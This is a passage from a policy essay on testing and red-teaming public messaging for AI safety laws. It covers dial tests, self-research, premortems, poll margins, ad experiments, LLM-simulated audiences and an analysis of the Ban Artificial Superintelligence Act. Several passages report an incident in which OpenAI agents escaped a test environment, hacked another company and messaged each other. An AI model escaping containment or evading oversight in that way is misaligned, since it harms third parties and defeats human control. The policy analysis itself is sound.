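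The positive account won much more support for a policy that matched it closely, raising support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. Advocates of a testing law may likewise gain more from a message about tests than from a general warning about AI. No group read both accounts, so the experiment does not show how people respond to the two together.

Supporting a policy also does not always lead to acting on it. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary of *a registered report megastudy* on 13,000 Americans, climate messages changed people's beliefs but not how much they donated to environmental causes. Social Change Lab measured willingness to act in a British trial of AI messages with 3,467 adults, published in March 2026. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100. Job loss, which came first in the American survey, scored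 58. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a stated intention, but signing a petition at the end of a survey is much easier than calling a legislator or changing a vote.

### The dial tests of 2026

Only one AI study in this section tested a full script for each side, and it used small discussion groups. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial or move a slider up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software plots the group's average setting over time, so researchers can see which sentences made it rise or fall. A moderator then asks the participants why.

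Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a four-step script that begins with problems people already see, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moves to emerging dangers, future catastrophes and finally specific rules. The rules include government testing, incident reports, an emergency "kill switch" and tighter chip export controls.

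In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Doubters still saw the risk as conjecture or scaremongering. A likely reason, which Engagious does not test, is that a chief executive who warns about his own product while still selling it is less credible. Listeners can conclude that he is exaggerating its power or, as David Sacks had said of Anthropic, that he wants rules that suit his company.

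Before the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of how OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The future dangers described in the script now seemed plausible to them, and Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that people need an example they can picture.

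Besides adding the incident, the August script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had not persuaded users who did not feel any dumber, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. No group heard the old script with only the incident added, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Focus groups usually have around ten members, and one confident speaker can sway the discussion, so they are better for finding arguments than for measuring how many voters accept them.

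The July groups also supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a future catastrophe, so advocates of testing and incident reports may not need to convince people of the extinction risk first. But none of the rules was a pause or a ban, which would be hard to justify to someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy.

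Engagious also played a techno-optimist script, which promised longer lives, more food, a richer economy and an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Participants did not believe many of the claims and doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem.

### The result an opponent could most easily overturn

The weak performance of the techno-optimist script is the finding most open to attack, because a well-funded opponent would use a different script. The tobacco companies did not defend cigarettes in California, and Leading the Future did not praise AI in its advertisement against Bores. Engagious wrote both sides' messages while looking for an effective case for safety rules, and it revised the safety script after the first round. An industry campaign would test and revise its own messages just as carefully.

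The participants' own objections would make stronger counter-messages. Some conservative men worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States regulated itself, although most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or governments to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" An opponent could tell conservatives that bureaucrats would hand the lead to China, and tell liberals that the largest companies would end up writing the rules. These arguments might still lose, since most voters in the forced-choice poll on China preferred stricter rules, but they would be a harder test of the safety script.

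The effect of the OpenAI incident should be harder to reverse, because it is a real event that the company disclosed. Opponents could still call it proof that voluntary safety works, arguing that OpenAI reported the problem itself and that nobody was hurt. They could also wait for the shock to fade. Engagious measured the reactions of people who had just heard the story for the first time, and Chong and Druckman's work on timing suggests that much of the effect would be gone before a vote months later.

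Opponents can use the finding that extinction messages do poorly. Even if advocates lead with jobs and children, a super PAC can fill its advertisements with the advocates' most extreme predictions, so that voters hear the least persuasive part of the case most often.

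## How political campaigns attack their own plans first

The Engagious dial tests did not include anyone trying to beat the safety message. Election campaigns know that an opponent will look for flaws in their plans, and some look for those flaws first. Issue groups can copy most of these campaigns' methods.

### Research on one's own side

Many campaigns pay someone to find damaging material about the opponent, and careful ones also have a researcher investigate their own candidate. Robinson, in *Before The Ads, Before The Polls*, describes this self-research as an internal audit. The researcher looks for awkward quotes, old posts, questionable votes and gaps in disclosures, and the campaign then decides how to explain or fix each one. Campaigns & Elections' *4 Ways Research Can Ready a Candidate* calls it "inoculation research" and recommends doing it before the launch. Asking the candidate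 is not enough, because people forget things. The Campaign Workshop's *The Importance of Self-Research for Political Candidates* gives the example of a tax lien from 15 years ago. The researcher compiles the weaknesses in a "book," ideally with the evidence for each, the attack an opponent could build on it and a proposed answer.

One of these books, *Research Dossier J.D. Vance* (2024), leaked in 2024. The Trump campaign had compiled it while considering Vance for vice-president. Under "potential vulnerabilities", it outlines a "potential opposition narrative" about his anti-Trump record. Two people confirmed to Politico that the 271-page file was genuine, according to ABC News' *News outlets were leaked insider material from the Trump campaign*. According to a journalist's reading of the file, relayed in AlterNet's *'Looks like a coverup'*, the list of weaknesses left out Vance's remark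 about "childless cat ladies", which became the basis of one of the best-known attacks on him. If that reading is right, people working for Trump may have paid most attention to what Vance had said about Trump, just as any team is likely to find the flaws it already worries about.

The leak also shows that opponents can use a self-research book against the campaign that commissioned it. Hackers obtained this one even though every page was marked "Privileged & Confidential". Advocacy groups also face the risk of subpoenas like the one OpenAI sent to Encode, so they should ask a lawyer how to commission such a file before anyone writes it.

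An issue group's own past matters more than a candidate's. The Campaign Workshop's *Getting Started with Advocacy Opposition Research* advises groups to study their funders, their supporters and how the community sees them. An AI safety group that did this would have seen that it depended on a few wealthy donors before David Sacks attacked it for that. It would also check its staff's former employers, since Bores's opponents attacked him over an old job.

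### Murder boards

A murder board is a rehearsal in which colleagues question a speaker as harshly as a hostile committee would. The term comes from the US military, and White House staff use these sessions to prepare nominees for Senate hearings. The organisers choose questioners who know the subject and do not work for the speaker, and give them the self-research book and the opponents' published arguments. The questioners question the speaker for an hour or more, without stopping to help, in a room arranged like the real one. Afterwards the team reviews a recording, rewrites the weak answers and repeats the session.

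A murder board produces a list of likely questions with agreed answers. The questions that nobody could answer well are more valuable, because some of them expose a flaw in the proposal. A murder board for SB 1047, for instance, might have shown the bill's supporters that the perjury clause was easier to drop than to explain. Evidence that murder boards work is mostly anecdotal, and their value depends on whether the questioners try to win.

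### Assigned and sincere dissent

Groups that want a hostile questioner usually appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the plan. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared devil's advocates with members who really disagreed. Sincere dissent led people to produce more ideas and better ones, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate held the opinion he or she was arguing. In a related experiment, devil's advocates prompted people to think of more support for their original view. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2002 that a devil's advocate made groups somewhat less inclined to look only for information that confirmed their choice, but that real disagreement worked better.

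These were short laboratory tasks with little at stake, and an assigned critic is probably still better than none. But the findings are a reason to recruit red team members who doubt the plan, such as a former industry lobbyist or an academic who opposed the last bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute did something like this in 2024 when it wrote a poll on SB 1047 with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill.

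### Premortems

A team that has no sincere critic can make criticism easier to voice by running a premortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. The leader tells the team to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed completely. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why. The leader then goes round the room, taking one reason from each person at a time, until the lists run out. The team picks the most serious reasons and changes the plan to address them. Because the leader has asked everyone to explain the failure, junior members can describe the plan's flaws without being disloyal.

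The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein's argument draws on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave longer explanations for an event when they treated it as certain. This certainty mattered more than whether the event was set in the past or the future. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. Neither study shows that the method leads to better plans, and a longer list of possible causes of failure can include many that would never occur. A premortem also draws only on what the team already knows.

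### A two-sided poll, worked through

Pollsters can test the public's reaction directly. They ask whether people support a measure, read out the arguments from both sides, and ask again after each one. Suppose that advocates in the invented state with the AI testing bill commission a poll of 1,000 voters, and that it produces these results:

| Point in the interview | Support for the bill |
|---|---|
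| Before any argument | 60% |
| After the supporters' argument | 66% |
| After the opponents' argument | 51% |

The 9-point fall from the first answer to the last is a better basis for planning than the 15-point drop from 66%, because support reached 66% only while the advocates were speaking unopposed.

The margin of error on a single figure from 1,000 people is about 3 points, but the margin on the fall is different. The same people answered both questions, so what matters is how many changed their minds. Say 130 people abandoned the bill between the first question and the last, and 40 came round to it. As shares of the sample, *b* = 0.13 left and *c* = 0.04 joined, and *n* is 1,000:

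margin = 1.96 × √[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) ÷ *n*] = 1.96 × √[(0.17 − 0.0081) ÷ 1,000] ≈ 0.025

The measured fall is therefore 9 points, and the real one is probably within 2.5 points of that. The advocates can be confident that support fell, but not that they kept a majority, because the final 51% has its own margin of 3 points. The margin on the fall is also larger in smaller groups. Among 250 independents who switched at the same rates, it would be 5 points, so a fall of 4 could be due to chance.

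People who hear the arguments one after another may guess what the pollster wants, or stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Asking each question of a separate random group avoids this, but with 1,000 people in each group the margin of error on the same fall rises to 4.3 points. A cheaper precaution is to reverse the order of the arguments for half the sample, because people tend to remember the last thing they heard.

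None of these margins accounts for slanted wording, which probably explains why two polls on SB 1047 in August 2024 disagreed so widely. The advocates should therefore have a sincere opponent write the opposing argument. They should also run a version in which the attack goes unanswered, since voters rarely hear both sides equally often.

### Randomised tests of advertisements

An advertisement test measures the effect of a finished video, whereas a poll tests a summary of an argument. The campaign sends several videos to a testing company, which recruits people online and randomly assigns each person to watch one of the videos or an unrelated film, for example about texting while driving. Everyone then rates how likely they are to vote for the candidate from 0 to 10. The difference in ratings between a video's viewers and the unrelated film's viewers estimates the video's effect.

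Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed every qualifying test that one company, Swayable, ran for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 146 experiments, 617 advertisements and about 500,000 people. Since it includes the failures, it gives a fairer picture than the results campaigns choose to publish. Effects are in points on a 100-point scale:

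| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Typical distance from the average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly Congress and state offices | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, the same kinds of office | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The paper's text gives the first spread as 1.5, but the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects it to 1.4. The differences between advertisements are small, but they are about half the size of the average effect, so one advertisement often works 50% better than another. People answered straight after watching, and Hewitt and colleagues estimate that effects in a real campaign are about a hundredth of the survey effects.

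Hewitt and colleagues' research assistants rated each advertisement for features that consultants and academics think important, such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts. None predicted success consistently across all three sets of elections. "Pushiness", meaning how bluntly an advertisement told viewers what to think, came closest, but it was tested only on the 2020 advertisements. In both sets of races that year, pushier advertisements did more to make people like the candidate but were no better at changing how they planned to vote. Even together, the main features explained at most 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice. What worked in 2018 often didn't work in 2020, so a campaign can't rely on a list of rules.

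Hewitt and colleagues estimated the value of testing by simulating Senate campaigns. They assumed that $200 of television advertising wins one vote, an advertisement costs $15,000 to make and each test subject costs $2.50. The best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing. A campaign with $1 million gained 1,581 votes from this, on top of the 5,000 its money would otherwise buy, and one with $5 million gained 15,197 on top of 25,000. Testing therefore raised the smaller campaign's return by about a third and the larger one's by about 60%, so in the simulation it increased the advantage of having more money.

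The simulation assumes that the advertisements that do best in surveys also do best on television, which nobody has properly tested. The archive excludes issue advertisements, the kind an AI safety group would run. Several of the paper's authors also have a financial interest in Swayable. In a marketing piece, *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, Swayable reports that the top tenth of its tested advertisements persuade people whatever the topic. That is partly true by construction, because the top tenth of any set of test results will include some lucky ones. A campaign should test its winner again before spending heavily on it.

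### Simulated audiences

Some companies offer to replace the test subjects with a language model. They give the model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, ask how that person would answer, and repeat this for hundreds of invented people. New Statesman (2026) reports that political campaigns already use such tools, and one firm, Aaru, boasts that its technology is "used to select candidates for office". The Pew Research Center refuses to use them to measure opinion and interviews only real people.

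Language models are fairly good at ranking messages. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. They were also accurate for studies published after the model's training data ended, so the model was not just reproducing memorized results. But it overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley. He also notes that combining its forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. A campaign could use such a model to cut 40 draft messages to eight, then test those on people.

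The models do worse at estimating how many people hold an opinion, especially a new one. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, built the strongest simulated poll they could. It came within 2.1 points of real polls on approval of President Trump, a question that pollsters have asked thousands of times. It missed by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela, and its average error among Democrats was 13.8 points. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 barely changed the error, because the error came from the model. Morris, Leff and Enns work for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, but they published their method in detail. Opinion on AI policy is recent and only loosely tied to party, so it probably resembles the questions the model got wrong.

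Simulated people are also too alike. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared them with a survey of values in Singapore and found that they reproduced only about a quarter of the real variation in opinion. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, said in an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that models imitate the average person well but miss the outliers, who often change other people's minds. He would allow parties to use simulated groups for internal brainstorming, but not for a decision they cannot reverse, such as joining an alliance.

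A language model can simulate people's answers realistically and still give the wrong estimate of a message's effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used language models to simulate a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The models matched individual answers nearly as well as ordinary statistical methods did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large. When Li and Ji chose the instructions that made the answers most realistic, the estimated effects got worse in eight of nine cases. Errors were largest for behavior, as opposed to beliefs. The three models were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better.

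Training a model on audience behaviour can help it predict which message people will respond to. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, gave models pairs of headlines that a news site had tested on its readers. Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model, picked the more clicked headline 72% of the time when simply asked. A much smaller model trained on the site's past clicks picked it 86.5% of the time. A campaign could train a model on its own past tests, but the training may go out of date quickly if Hewitt and colleagues are right that the winning features change between elections.

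Advocates for AI rules can already buy this kind of service. Safe to Say, an anonymous website, offers to test messages about AI governance on simulated audiences. It claims that the word "ban" lowers support by 9 to 20 points compared with "standards", but cites no study. Switching to "standards" would also be useless to a group that wants a ban, because the word describes a different policy.

There is stronger evidence for using models as writers. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write persuasive messages on immigration and education and tested them on about 3,700 people. The messages moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and those tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A small group can therefore draft dozens of messages cheaply and spend its money on testing them. Opponents can do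 the same with newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models persuaded people more than real campaign advertisements did.

### Role-played contests

All the tests so far use a fixed attack, but a real opponent changes an attack that fails. In a role-played contest, one team runs the advocates' campaign, another tries to defeat it, and a third plays the legislators or the governor. The opposing team gets a realistic budget and a calendar, and it must be allowed to win. The advocates announce their first step, the opponents reply, and the officials react. The teams go through several rounds while someone records each move, including where the plan failed and what nobody had expected.

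In a 2002 study, forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested role-play on six real conflicts whose details he had disguised. People who only read a description of the conflict predicted the outcome correctly 28% of the time, game theorists 37%, and groups who acted out the conflict 64%. In 2011 Green and Scott Armstrong found that people asked to think hard about each party's point of view, without acting it out, did little better than guessing. This suggests that advocates would predict the industry's moves better by having people play the industry than by meeting to discuss what it might do. But forecasters in these studies chose from a short list of possible outcomes, and a legislative fight has many more.

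### What the methods miss

Murder boards, polls and advertisement tests mostly deal with what people say in public, but Trent Lott's calculation in 1998 and the rewriting of the RAISE Act took place in private. Polls cannot show what one governor will do, and officials seldom admit to an interest in a donor or a future job.

A red team can study such a person from the public record. It begins by listing everyone who could stop or rewrite the measure alone, and when each of them could act. For each name it collects donors, the date of the next election, known ambitions, former aides who now lobby, and past statements on the subject. It then sets out what the person would gain or lose from every available choice. For the governor in the invented state, who hopes to run for president, the result might look like this:

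| Choice | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the bill | Credit with the two-thirds of voters who favour it | Money from AI investors, and perhaps advertisements against the governor |
| Veto it | The investors' goodwill | A bad week of headlines, and blame if an accident follows |
| Sign it after a private rewrite | Credit for signing, and most of the investors' goodwill | Very little, unless someone explains what changed |

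In the table, the rewrite looks like the governor's easiest choice, so the advocates should plan for it before the bill passes. They could publish a short list of the clauses that matter most, persuade the sponsors to commit publicly to keeping them, and prepare a plain comparison to release the day a rewrite appears. In the role-played contest, someone should play the governor using this table, while the opposing team looks for the smallest offer that would change the governor's choice.

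Every entry needs a label showing whether it rests on a document, a statement on the record or a guess. Nancy Pelosi's technology shares were documented, but their influence on her view of SB 1047 was a guess. Treating a guess as fact could lead advocates to insult an official who merely disagrees with them. The map should also contain nothing that reads like a plan to threaten anyone, since it could leak as the Vance file did.

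The method is untested in this form, but advocates could check it against past cases. They could give several teams the facts of the RAISE Act as they stood in June 2025, with the names and state changed, and ask what the governor would do. If few teams predict that the governor would rewrite the bill, the map is incomplete.

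## The proposed ban on superintelligence, tested against likely attacks

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a letter in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The companies did not pause. In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The signers ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist.

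The statement is one sentence long, so people who disagree about almost everything else could sign it. A bill must also define superintelligence, set penalties for building it and deal with other countries, and opponents can attack each of those choices.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Tex.), who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. The ban would cover any system that outperforms humans cognitively in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

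The Act would also forbid systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The text lists six traits, any one of which would bring a system under the ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

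Work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, would stop at once and stay paused until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call "the corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

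In November Casar proposed a narrower ban. He posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on this alone should be a priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican support. Another Democrat, Ro Khanna of California, had already announced plans for a broad AI bill that would temporarily ban recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

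### The claim and the people who must accept it

Supporters claim that nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Some describe the danger more strongly than others. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Cerón Uribe's version is easier to defend, because showing that catastrophe is unlikely would not refute it.

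The Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If Democrats have 56 senators and 261 representatives, as Hashim thought possible after the election, they could pass it in the House without Republican votes but would need four Republican senators to end debate. Trump would probably veto it, since he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted for the Act.

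The Act would also put a new official, the head of the department, in charge of the rules that would end the pause. The president would choose this official, and a president who disliked the law could appoint an industry ally who would issue weak rules and let development resume within months. If the president left the department's posts empty, the pause could continue without any rules. Companies that lost in Congress would therefore have good reason to move their lobbying to the department.

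### The strongest opposing case and the likely advertisement

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, is a more dangerous opponent for the sponsors than a company would be, because he shares much of their aim. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) supports an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a ban that is permanent and binds only one country. The strongest case against the Act combines these objections with the problem of defining superintelligence, so that even someone who fears superintelligence might not want to outlaw it with this text.

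An advertisement would be cruder, and might say that Sanders wants to take away the AI on your phone and jail the people who made it while China races ahead. On the day of the announcement, a post on X made a similar claim, that all AI development in the United States would stop. This was false, because the pause covers only the most heavily trained systems. When Marcus reproduced the post, it had 309,000 views, compared with 111,000 for Sanders's own.

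### Whether it outlaws today's AI

The definitions are a real flaw. The sponsors' own press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and Reason points out that both abilities are on the list of banned traits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's use in research. A defender could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the sponsors also used the word "automate" without any such qualifier.

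Casar is right that the bill would not pause all AI systems, since many have none of the listed traits, but the leading models now on sale seem to have several. Because the bill uses the word "possess", it could also apply to a university that keeps a copy of an open model. Some supporters may want to withdraw today's strongest models, but that is a different policy from banning superintelligence, and people who support one may not support the other.

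Criminal penalties make the vagueness a more serious problem. The Act punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and an engineer can hardly know whether some ability "could lead to" superintelligence. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids.

The sponsors have already fixed one definition. Their summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, but the text they introduced on 23 September requires a system to do better than people in most of them. They could also delete "could lead to" and replace each trait with a measured threshold that triggers a government review. Only people who knowingly build a system after the government has refused permission would then face prison.

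The skinny bill needs the same care. The Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a flat ban would stop ordinary work. Casar could instead require a person to approve each change that an AI system chooses and makes to its successors. Companies might have someone approve the changes without reading them, so the rule would also need inspections and a limit on how many changes one person may approve.

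### What China would do

Sanders and Casar would direct the State Department to seek international agreements, but their domestic ban would start whether or not China signed one. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an agreement. He replied that no other industry regulates itself through voluntary commitments. His reply answers companies that want to police themselves, but someone worried about China could accept it and still oppose the ban.

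Sanders compared the task with nuclear arms control, telling Cappelletti that Reagan was "smart enough" to sit down with Gorbachev. But the treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed bound both sides, so the comparison supports an agreement more than a ban that one country adopts alone.

The strength of the objection depends on whether the builder of a superintelligence could control it. If nobody could, an American lead is not worth having, and the danger falls somewhat if one country stops, even if the other continues. If the first country to build it could control it, stopping alone might give China enormous power. Trump takes the second view. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, adding that the United States was ahead "by a lot". Advocates can cite that claimed lead, because a country that is far ahead has time to negotiate.

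The poll that asked voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead suggests that the China argument can be beaten, but the poll did not mention a ban. Some company leaders have also said that their objection is to stopping alone. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would stop too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said much the same in February about slowing down.

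A reciprocal ban would test whether opponents who cite competition with China mean it. Congress could impose a domestic pause of fixed length and make the permanent ban take effect once the United States and China had agreed on inspections. However, anyone who wanted to stop the permanent ban could then do so by stalling the talks. A dispute over how many inspections to allow kept underground tests out of the 1963 test-ban treaty. Advocates would have to decide whether to accept the risk that the ban never starts or hold out for an unconditional ban that Congress will not pass.

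### The lost benefits

Opponents will say that a ban would lead to deaths, because a more capable AI might cure diseases. Casar anticipated this and told reporters that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". The objection does not work against a ban in general, because researchers could keep using narrower systems, but it is stronger against two parts of the Act.

One likely attack is that the ban is permanent. The Statement on Superintelligence includes conditions for lifting the prohibition, but the Act, as its sponsors describe it, has none. If scientists learned to control superintelligence, Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could use that knowledge. A future Congress might be too divided to do so, and a patient waiting for a treatment could fairly complain about the delay. The sponsors could copy the statement's conditions into the bill and specify who would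 judge whether they had been met.

The other is the open-ended pause. Federal agencies often take years to write major rules, and this one would first have to hire its staff. A deadline would help, with Congress voting on whether to extend the pause if the department missed it. But a deadline would also give companies a reason to delay the rules in court until the pause ran out, so Congress would have to vote before then.

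The techno-optimist script that Engagious tested did badly, but it promised gains that nobody had yet seen. An advertisement about losing a tool people already use would probably work better. Washington's voters, for example, protected their natural gas in 2024 on the same day they kept the carbon law. The precursor list makes such an advertisement partly true, so fixing the definitions would weaken this attack too.

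### Alarmism and self-interest

The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026), a conservative attack on the proposal, calls AI a "convenient excuse" for the "socialist senator" to demand more government control. Such critics can point to Sanders's other proposals. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the spring, would halt data centre construction until Congress passes safeguards. To someone who distrusts Sanders, the ban can look like another part of a programme against business.

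His motives have no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous, and the complaint about them gives supporters of the ban nothing to fix. They could fix the proposal for a new Cabinet department. Reason mocks the idea that saving humanity requires one, and conservatives in the Engagious groups mistrusted bureaucracy. SB 1047's sponsor moved its planned regulator into an existing agency, and Sanders and Casar could do the same without weakening the ban.

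The best answer to the charge of alarmism is the companies' own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes that Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its technology outran its safeguards, and that OpenAI and Meta made similar commitments in 2025. Conservatives in the dial tests dismissed warnings from chief executives, but those warnings were predictions, and a broken promise is a different kind of evidence. Nobody has published a test of this argument.

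The same announcement quotes messages that OpenAI's escaped agents sent one another, such as "We should obey collective". These are memorable, but an opponent can say that the models were imitating science fiction. OpenAI's delay of nearly two weeks in noticing the breach would be harder to ridicule.

The charge of self-interest is weak against the Act's supporters inside the companies, because they are asking the government to stop their own employers. Disagreement among people who fear AI is more useful to the industry. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Opponents can quote the Alliance and Marcus without appearing themselves, much as the tobacco companies kept out of sight in California. Advocates could reduce this problem by showing the draft to sympathetic critics before releasing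 it. The sponsors also need Republican support. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon have found common cause against data centres, which makes a conservative co-sponsor conceivable.

### An illustrative fall in support

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults with its statement. In it, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. The table shows how that 64% would change if support shifted as it did in past campaigns. The results are illustrative and do not predict a vote.

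| Past campaign | Change in support (points) | Illustrative support for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| California's Proposition 56, September poll to vote | +5 | 69% |
| Californian initiatives that started at 51% and faced twice the money | −11 | 53% |
| California's Proposition 29, March poll to vote | −17 | 47% |
| Washington's 2018 carbon fee, compared with similar voters in other states | −20 | 44% |

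If the ban lost the same fraction of its supporters as the Californian initiatives did, rather than the same number of percentage points, its support would end at 50%, not 53%. The starting figure is also generous, because the question described only the idea of a ban and didn't mention prison terms, a new department or China.

Unlike the cigarette tax and the carbon fee, a ban on a future technology takes nothing from voters, so its support might fall less if the bill leaves today's AI alone. If the bill keeps the precursor list, opponents can tell voters what they would lose, and the outcomes in the lower rows become more likely. A two-sided test of both versions of the bill would show how much support the list loses.

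### An illustrative calculation for a sponsor

The country has no national referendum, so public opinion matters mostly through what legislators expect it to do to them. Suppose that a share *s* of voters choose a candidate on this issue alone and would otherwise split evenly. After the counter-campaign, a share *p* of them support the ban and a share *q* oppose it. Attack advertisements paid for by the industry, perhaps on some unrelated subject, cost the sponsor *a* points. The change in the sponsor's margin over a rival is then:

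change in margin = *s* × (*p* − *q*) − *a*

For low salience, take *s* as 3%, the share who called AI the country's most important problem in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll. For high salience, assume 20%. Assume that the attack costs one point, which may be too much, since Hewitt and colleagues found that advertisements have tiny effects in real campaigns. All the results are illustrative:

| Support and opposition after the counter-campaign | Low salience | High salience |
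|---|---|---|
| 64% to 36% | −0.2 points | +4.6 points |
| 53% to 47% | −0.8 points | +0.2 points |
| 47% to 53% | −1.2 points | −2.2 points |

At low salience the sponsor loses votes in every row, because hardly anyone rewards the sponsorship and the advertisements run anyway. The loss is about a point or less, which would matter only in a close race. A legislator who fears sponsoring the ban is probably worried about something the formula leaves out, such as years of hostile spending or a future job.

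High salience makes sponsoring the bill very attractive if support holds at 64%, but roughly doubles the damage to sponsors if support falls to 47%. Advocates who raise salience before fixing the bill could therefore hurt their own sponsors. At 53% support, about 17% of voters would have to base their vote on this issue for the sponsor to break even.

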